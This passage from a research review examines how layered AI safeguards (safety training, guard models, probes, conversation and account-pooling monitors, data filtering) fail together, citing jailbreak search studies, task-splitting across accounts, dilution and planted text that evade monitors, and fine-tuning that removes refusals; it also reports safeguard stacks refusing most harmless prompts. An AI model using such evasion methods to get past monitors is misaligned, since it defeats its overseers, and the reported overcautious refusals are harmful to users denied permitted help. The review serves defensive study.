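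Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why separate teams are not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the two versions fail together more often than that.

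The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose that 80% of harmful requests each have a 5% chance of getting past a typical safeguard, and the other 20% each have an 80% chance. Each safeguard then fails on 20% of requests overall. Independence predicts that 4% of requests get past two such safeguards, but the formula gives 13%, and φ is 0.56. The two safeguards share no code, training data or mechanism, and they fail together only because some requests are hard for both.

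Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B. The variance becomes a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Two safeguards with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because the covariance between their failure rates can be negative. Suppose a trained model fails on 30% of attacks in rare languages and 10% of attacks disguised as ordinary science, while a monitor fails on 10% and 30%. If the two kinds of attack are equally common and the safeguards fail independently within each kind, both fail on 3% of attacks, compared with 4% if their failures were independent overall.

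This version of the model is more relevant because safety fine-tuning and a transcript monitor are different methods. It doesn't determine how strongly their failures are correlated, or even whether the correlation is positive or negative. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, and they conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence.

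These models also assume a fixed mix of inputs, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, whereas an attacker chooses inputs after learning what the safeguards have in common. Safeguards can perform well on average over many attacks even if a few attacks, such as the split tasks described earlier, get past all of them.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because correlation between failures can be measured only if failures occur. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, and repeated the whole search three times with different random seeds. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced.

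The main attack was a genetic search, which put different combinations of stock framing sentences around the request and kept the most promising ones. It tried a median of 720 prompts per request. In a second attack, a language model read each reply and rewrote its prompt, with a median of 24 tries. Both attacks were designed to produce a single successful prompt, not a conversation.

| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded |
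|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
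| Perturbation aggregator | Changes characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Checks the prompt and the reply with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that did much to stop the genetic search, yet the rewriting attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard detects stock framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack makes the request itself look harmless. They consider the guard still useful because 81% of the rewriting attacks failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The guard's measured benefit against this attack was therefore about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its true benefit may be somewhat larger, because the attacks on the guard started from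 prompts that had worked on the unprotected model.

### Separate attacks on the same requests

One test for overlap is whether the same harmful requests succeed against different safeguards when the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard. Across the 15 pairs formed by the six safeguards other than the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

As a baseline for that result, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly against the unprotected model, and two such runs agreed at an average φ of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs were nominally above this level, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The data therefore cannot distinguish any pair from two attacks on the unprotected model, so they do not show a serious shared weakness.

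Most of the association came from the difficulty of the requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. With the rewriting attack, the baseline was 0.296 and the drop was 48%. Again, no pair stood out from the baseline.

This result is weak evidence about how much the failures of effective safeguards overlap. Most of the safeguards barely changed the attack's success rate, so comparing two of them was almost the same as comparing two attacks on the unprotected model, which made this result likely.

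The pairs that include the guard model had φ between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values don't show that the guard fails almost independently of the other safeguards, because the maximum possible φ is very low here. With breach rates of 3% for the guard and 72% for the likelihood filter, φ can be at most about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. This is consistent with complete overlap, in which every request that got past the guard also got past the filter. If the two failed independently, about six or seven of the nine requests that got past the guard would also have got past the filter, and nine requests are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

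### The same prompts for every safeguard

In a deployed system, all the safeguards receive the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on all 800 final prompts from their searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1 with each other, the highest possible, because neither blocked any prompts and the user always received the unprotected model's reply. Each also had a φ of 1 when compared with using no safeguard.

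Neither the filter's threshold nor the probe's was strict enough to catch these attacks, but a developer who saw only the first of those figures might conclude that the two share a blind spot and replace one with a different mechanism. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds to block 1% of ordinary instructions. They recommend including the unprotected model in every such test, which makes inactive safeguards easy to spot.

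### Attacks on the whole stack

With all seven layers in place, the genetic search succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 of 300 against the guard model alone. That difference is far too small to show that the other six layers helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked those six without the guard.

| Estimate for the six layers | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
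| Requests that succeeded in all six separate attacks | 47.3% |
| Direct attack on the six layers together | 57.3% |
| Attack on the best of the six alone | 64.7% |

A developer who assumed that the layers failed independently would have expected 14%. A developer who allowed for overlap between requests would still have been ten percentage points too optimistic. The six layers together outperformed the best single layer by only about seven points. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked in the same way outperformed its stronger member.

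Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the ten-point gap to interactions that appear only when the layers run together. Luck in the search is another possible explanation. A request counts towards the 47.3% only if all six separate searches succeeded, and any of them might have failed by chance. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a 74% success rate and correlated at φ = 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The same method would then predict 67% for a "stack" of two absent safeguards, when the true rate is 74%. That seven-point error is close to the gaps of seven to nine points that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for their four pairs. Their practical advice holds either way, because separate tests underestimated how often attacks succeed against the combined layers.

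The false refusals are better evidence of interaction between layers, because measuring them involved no random search. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts matched in subject to the harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8%, the model with the guard 26%, and the model with all seven layers 83%. Adding six layers to the guard more than tripled the false refusals and reduced breaches by two in 300 attempts.

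Overlap between safeguards reduces total false refusals, because a prompt that two safeguards wrongly block is refused only once. If the seven safeguards had refused independently, 81% of the harmless prompts would have been refused by at least one. The actual figure was 60%. But the full stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone, probably because the refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator change the reply that other layers then act on. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the full stack refused 398. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, since both sets consist of unusually sensitive prompts.

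### The guard around a better-trained model

None of the seven safeguards is safety fine-tuning. Alotaibi and Ahmed did repeat the experiment with Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size that refuses much more readily, so their results offer a rough comparison of the guard's effect with weaker and stronger safety training:

| Guarded model | Breaches without the guard | Breaches with the guard | Second figure as a share of the first |
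|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, weak safety training | 222 of 300 (74%) | 9 of 300 (3%) | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, stronger safety training | 44 of 300 (14.7%) | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 9% |

If the guard failed independently of the model, it should reduce breaches by the same factor in both rows. But it was about half as effective, in relative terms, with the better-trained model. This could mean that the attacks that get past good safety training are also harder for the guard to catch.

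The counts are too small to show that the guard's effect differs between the two models. If its true effect were the same for both, at least four of the 13 breaches that occurred with the guard in place would fall on Llama-2-7B by chance about 15% of the time. That calculation also treats 300 attempts as independent, although they are three runs on the same 100 requests. Reliably distinguishing a 4% share from a 9% share would take roughly 380 independent successful attacks on each model, and the search produced 44 on Llama-2-7B.

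The starting rate of 14.7% is also doubtful. Prompts that the search generated to defeat the perturbation aggregator got harmful answers from the unprotected Llama-2-7B 42% of the time, so the direct attack on that model had missed many working prompts. If the starting rate were 42%, the guard's share would be 3%, and the apparent overlap would disappear.

The middle-layer probe gives clearer evidence that a monitor can duplicate a model's training. On Llama-2-7B it blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as without it (φ = 0.965) because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more (φ = 0.520), which means many of the prompts it blocked would otherwise have succeeded. A monitor's block rate alone is therefore a poor measure of what it adds to a trained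 model. The tests on prompts from Anthropic's first bounty left a similar question open.

### Two model judges, or one judge and fixed rules

A transcript monitor is usually a language model, like the model it watches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether language models miss the same harmful cases, using gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. The test had 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The gates were four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and a set of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules.

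Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of harmful actions that every gate misses, and g is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates. If two gates fail independently, n is 2. If their failures overlap completely, n is close to 1, or somewhat higher if one gate is more accurate than the other. Two of Yang's pairs show the contrast:

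| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Fixed rules and one of the judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

A gate could also refer an action to a human, which counts as a catch in the table. When Yang counted referrals as misses, two judges together were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with any of the other judges was equivalent to 1.3 layers.

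A gate's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other gates. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges would have caught every additional action anyway. Of the cases that groups of three judges missed, the original rules caught four times as many as a fourth judge did, even though the rules were less accurate than some of the judges.

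The results for pairs of judges are discouraging for a developer who uses another language model to monitor a safety-trained model. But the comparison is loose, because Yang's judges all had the same instructions and task, while a guarded model and its monitor have different ones. Anthropic's monitors also have special training that Yang's judges lacked. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges came from the difficulty of the cases, depending on how difficulty was measured.

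The good result for fixed rules depends even more on the setting. No attacker adapted to the gates, and anyone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 53% of the harmful cases among actions involving cloud services, which they were not designed for. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the rules and judges overlapped much more, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also failed Yang's formal test of independence, so the study supports no claim stronger than "no overlap detected". Fixed patterns would probably be even worse at recognising a harmful purpose that develops over several polite messages.

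### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues infer that an activation probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do, even though all three had similar training data. They base this on how similarly each pair of monitors ranked recorded attacks. Combining the probe with one of the text classifiers brought a large improvement, compared with a modest one from combining the two text classifiers.

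The improvement from combining monitors is better evidence about whether they fail together than the rank correlation is. The rank correlation covers all 7,000 or so recorded exchanges, but joint failure depends on the hundred or so that a monitor misses. Two monitors could rank the attacks they both catch differently and still miss the same hundred. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

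These were recorded attacks that nobody had written to deceive this probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment with Vicuna-7B, a simpler probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the genetic search had generated to get past it. Tests with fixed attacks can also overstate how well a whole stack of safeguards works. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed to defeat a system's layers in stages succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for conventional attacks.

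### A trained model and a conversation monitor

All these experiments used single prompts, single actions or recorded exchanges. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) come closest to testing this report's two safeguards in conversation. They ran publicly available jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, against six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One defence they tested, a monitor that adds up evidence over the conversation, missed 87.9% of the jailbreaks that succeeded against the models.

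The monitor gives each turn a score ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative otherwise. It keeps a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0

The monitor adds up the scores for each turn and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If attacks push the average score above zero, this rule detects them about as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms. But in a conversation like the five-turn example at the start, each message looks harmless alone. With invented scores of −1, −1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, the total stays at zero, since it cannot fall below that. Pratap and colleagues say the monitor failed because splitting a request across turns removes the upward trend that the rule needs. Their result is therefore evidence against adding up separate scores for each turn,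 but much weaker evidence about a classifier that judges the whole conversation at once, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier.

The 87.9% is also not enough to determine whether the monitor and the models' training fail together. That depends on how often the monitor also misses attacks that the model refuses. If it misses 87.9% of those too, φ is zero, and the monitor is simply weak. If it misses only 60% of them, and 30% of all attacks get past the model, φ is about 0.28, and most of the attacks the monitor catches are ones the model would have refused anyway.

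The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the attacker did not know which defence was in place. None of these studies measured how often a safety-trained model and a transcript monitor fail on the same multi-turn attacks when the attacker adapts to both, and no other published study seems to have done so.

It is hard to measure whether layered safeguards fail together. When a monitor blocks turn four, the model never answers turn five, so testers can't see whether its safety training would have resisted the attack. Testers can have the monitor record its verdicts without blocking, but then the attacker can't learn what it would have blocked and adapt. Strong safeguards also produce too few failures to correlate. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's January 2026 system, and one failure is not enough to calculate a correlation.

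## When a safeguard is missing or cannot see the attack

An attacker who splits a harmful task into permitted requests gets past both safeguards, as the proofs about permitted parts showed, unless the developer can connect conversations that look unrelated. Some deployments have only one working safeguard because users run the model on their own computers or the developer lets customers retrain it.

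### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Attackers already split harmful work into requests that look harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a less technical case from an OpenAI report, in which people applied for jobs fraudulently by asking language models for ordinary things, such as cover letters and answers to interview questions.

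Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. Their attacker had a weak model that never refused and limited access to a stronger, safety-trained one. The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. The attacker got 1.3% of the answers right by asking GPT-5 directly, 13.0% with the multi-turn Crescendo attack, and 45.3% by splitting the questions. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since the weak model always chose an option.

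Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting did no better than Crescendo (both about 53%), and one single-turn jailbreak reached 67.3%. Splitting helped most against the model that resisted jailbreaks best, so attackers may use it more as ordinary safeguards improve.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran a similar test with agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the tasks alone, but 37% to 40% of them when it supervised several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which knew the whole task. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over separate accounts. The harmful goal appeared only in the instructions given to the supervisor, and an attacker who runs the supervisor privately can keep those instructions out of any company's records.

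### Monitors that connect turns, sessions and accounts

A monitor can recover some of the missing evidence by judging several messages or conversations together (pooling). Researchers have tested this at three levels.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared a monitor that reads only the agent's latest message with one that reads the whole conversation so far. They started from 582 harmful tasks, each of which Chen and colleagues had divided into three to thirteen requests for a 2025 dataset, and had a language model write the agent's side of each conversation.

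Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues pooled each user's sessions. A classifier scores each prompt, the system keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts, and a language model reads them together to decide whether to block the user.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a system that groups related requests from all users into clusters. It converts each request into a list of numbers, with similar requests getting similar lists, and assigns it to a cluster. If a request looks moderately suspicious, or enough suspicious requests collect in its cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest. This review is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

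Khilar (2026) also pooled accounts, but to detect campaigns to copy a model by collecting its answers (*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*). Although these campaigns are not jailbreaks, the provider must likewise find accounts that secretly work together. Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction.

| What the monitor pools | Result without pooling | Result with pooling | False alarms |
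|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of one conversation (Pramod and colleagues) | 78.4% of attacks caught | 95.6% caught | Up to 10% of harmless conversations |
| One user's sessions (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues) | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 | Depend on the threshold |
| Accounts, cyber attacks (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues) | 55% of campaigns caught | 65.8% caught | 1.47% of harmless conversations |
| Accounts, model copying (Khilar) | Almost nothing caught | Caught in 86–100% of weeks | About 2% of weeks |

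Pooling helped in every test, but the rows are not comparable. In the third row, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests. This probably explains why the standard monitor's 55% is much higher than the one-fifth in the earlier test.

The user-level gain depended on which model read the stored prompts. The 0.86 is for Llama-3-70B, a general language model. A smaller safety classifier with extra training on these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

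An attacker can also dilute the evidence with harmless questions. Suppose a user sends 20 prompts that belong to an attack and 380 that do not. A monitor that reads only the latest 100 would see about five of the 20. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better, but only if the classifier ranks them well. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt outranks an attack prompt 24% of the time. On average, about 91 of the 380 harmless prompts would therefore rank above any given attack prompt, and the system stores only 30 prompts. Unrelated questions would be easier to distinguish from the attack prompts than the biology questions in the test were, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that dilution greatly increased false alarms for every classifier they tried.

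Brown, Bhargav and colleagues let six red-teamers attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The red-teamers knew how it worked and could see its scores. They sometimes got related requests assigned to separate clusters, which delayed the review, so the final design checks several nearby clusters. Some also planted text meant to mislead the language model that reads the pooled evidence. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions that contained such text (82%).

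The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that attackers had not deliberately spread across accounts. Adaptive attackers reuse variants of the same attack, and they continued to do so after changing accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but lengthening a conversation beyond the first few thousand tokens made little difference. The repeated attempts that make an adaptive attacker dangerous therefore also give this kind of monitor more evidence.

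### False alarms and privacy

The false alarm rates in these tests are high for a public service. Pramod and colleagues allowed 10%, which is 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's January 2026 system flagged. In the cyber test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means the monitor interrupts about 400 harmless conversations for every 272 attack conversations in the traffic. On a real service, attacks would be much rarer and the ratio much worse. Pooling was also less effective in that test than with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, where it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns.

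Honest users sometimes behave like a coordinated group. Students send in the same homework, and companies run the same scripts from several accounts. Khilar turns this into a limit on detection. Suppose that in any week there is a probability π that a group of honest users sends the same pattern of queries as the campaign, independently of other traffic. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, the chance that it detects the campaign in a given week is at most

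α / π

With α = 1% and π = 20%, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the detector in about 80% of weeks.

Khilar's high detection rates also come from small populations, where the 50 colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. Among 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector once the share fell to 2.5% or less. Attackers can also obtain far more than 50 accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported in 2026 that one copying effort had used about 24,000 fraudulent ones. Banning accounts after flagged attempts does much less to deter an attacker who can open that many.

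Knowing some of a campaign's accounts in advance makes it much easier to find the rest. Given 30% of the accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the total, although this test assumed a known campaign size and an ideal threshold. Providers can identify those first accounts from payment, network and device records, so the most promising way to find split tasks relies on identifying people as well as reading their prompts.

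Users lose more privacy as a monitor pools text from more conversations and accounts. A monitor for one conversation can discard the text when the conversation ends. A monitor for one user has to keep that user's most suspicious prompts, including ones that are only embarrassing or personal. A monitor for many accounts compares everyone's requests, and may show a model excerpts from an honest user's conversation because a stranger asked about something similar. None of these studies measures this loss of privacy, though Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and warn against using their results to justify blocking real users.

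They also found that monitors often flag conversations in which the agent refused to do anything harmful. They made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. If the developer bans users after several flags, someone could lose their account over requests the model refused.

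Monitors can also flag an attack at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first flag to come after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it completed the task. The best monitor's first flag fell in that window in only about half of the attacks, and most of the misses were too early. An early flag can stop an honest user, as can the lower threshold in the five-turn example.

Even a monitor that pools every account cannot connect questions put to different companies' models, unless the companies share records of their users.

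### What remains when anyone can download the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a transcript monitor. The developer can supply a classifier with the model but cannot make anyone use it. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can change the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning and other methods applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training aimed at removing them.

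The developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that even a jailbroken model lacks some of the dangerous knowledge. But an attacker can put the missing information in the prompt or train the model on it.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a form of this safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws:

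| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because much of hacking skill is general programming skill. The cuts also do little to stop an attacker who can download DeepSeek's model instead.

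Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the main stage (pretraining). The cuts therefore seem to apply to this later training, and anything Kimi K3 had already learned about cyberattacks may still be in the weights. Evidence about filtering from the start of training may not apply to such a model.

That evidence is fairly encouraging when measured in training steps, but less so in money. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, language models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on filtered data, withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on biological threats. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such training than defences added later. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald,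 McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone with a suitable dataset.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, tested training data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. These models can help with medical research but might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

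Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. On viral proteins, its average correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124. The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Most of the loss came from the retrovirus family, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza.

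The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, recovering the lost performance took at most 20 hours on one high-end processor, or about $79. This retraining used less than half a percent of the computation of the original training, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The institute's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), therefore calls the safeguard effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

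These prices are for small models. In the protein experiments, recovery cost more for larger models, and Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest protein model. Retraining it would take far more hardware and skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering biological models slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguard, so a lack of skill may become less of an obstacle.

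### Customers who can retrain a hosted model

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers. A customer could train away the model's refusals, as with open weights, but the developer can still read every conversation and block replies. The monitor should therefore keep working even after the refusals are gone.

*Deep Ignorance* supports the first half of this argument by showing that a little further training can remove some refusals. The same attack could be harder on a hosted service, where the developer can inspect a customer's fine-tuning data and reject harmful examples.

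The closest evidence for the second half comes from a model whose refusals were weak for another reason. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of an OpenAI model, with different safeguards, on requests about evading biological screening. An early version rarely refused when OpenAI's separate classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the tests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

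Monitors can therefore make up for a nearly complete failure of refusal training, at least on these requests. With monitors in place, a tester who tries only the finished product can also miss such a failure. SecureBio's result does not show how well the monitors would have worked against a customer who had retrained the model and then changed tactics after each block.

Such a customer might also be able to weaken the monitor. In the shopping-list example, an exchange classifier could decode the reply because the user had explained the code earlier in the conversation. If a customer teaches the model a code during fine-tuning, the explanation is in the training data and the conversation contains only the coded text. Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation might then miss the harm. The developer would also have to check the training data, or test the retrained model before allowing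 its use.

### How access decides which safeguard fails first

| Attacker's access | Safety fine-tuning | Transcript monitor | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation with a hosted model | Active | Active | Depends on the attack and the quality of each safeguard |
| Many sessions or accounts | Each request looks permitted | Each transcript looks harmless unless the monitor pools them | Both, for the same reason |
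| Fine-tuning of a hosted model | Further training can remove it | Still runs, but may not understand a learned code | Probably the safety fine-tuning |
| Downloaded weights | Further training can remove it | The user can leave it out | The monitor, at no cost |

An attacker will usually choose the easiest kind of access that gives enough help, so the safeguards on hosted models hardly matter if an open model can do the task. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The safeguards on a new hosted model therefore mainly limit access to abilities that open models have not yet matched, and a particular safeguard may be useful for only months.

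Attackers can also combine the two kinds of access, as in the experiment where an open model supervised hosted agents. The hosted model's safeguards could check only fragments of the attack, even though the attack succeeded because of that model's help.
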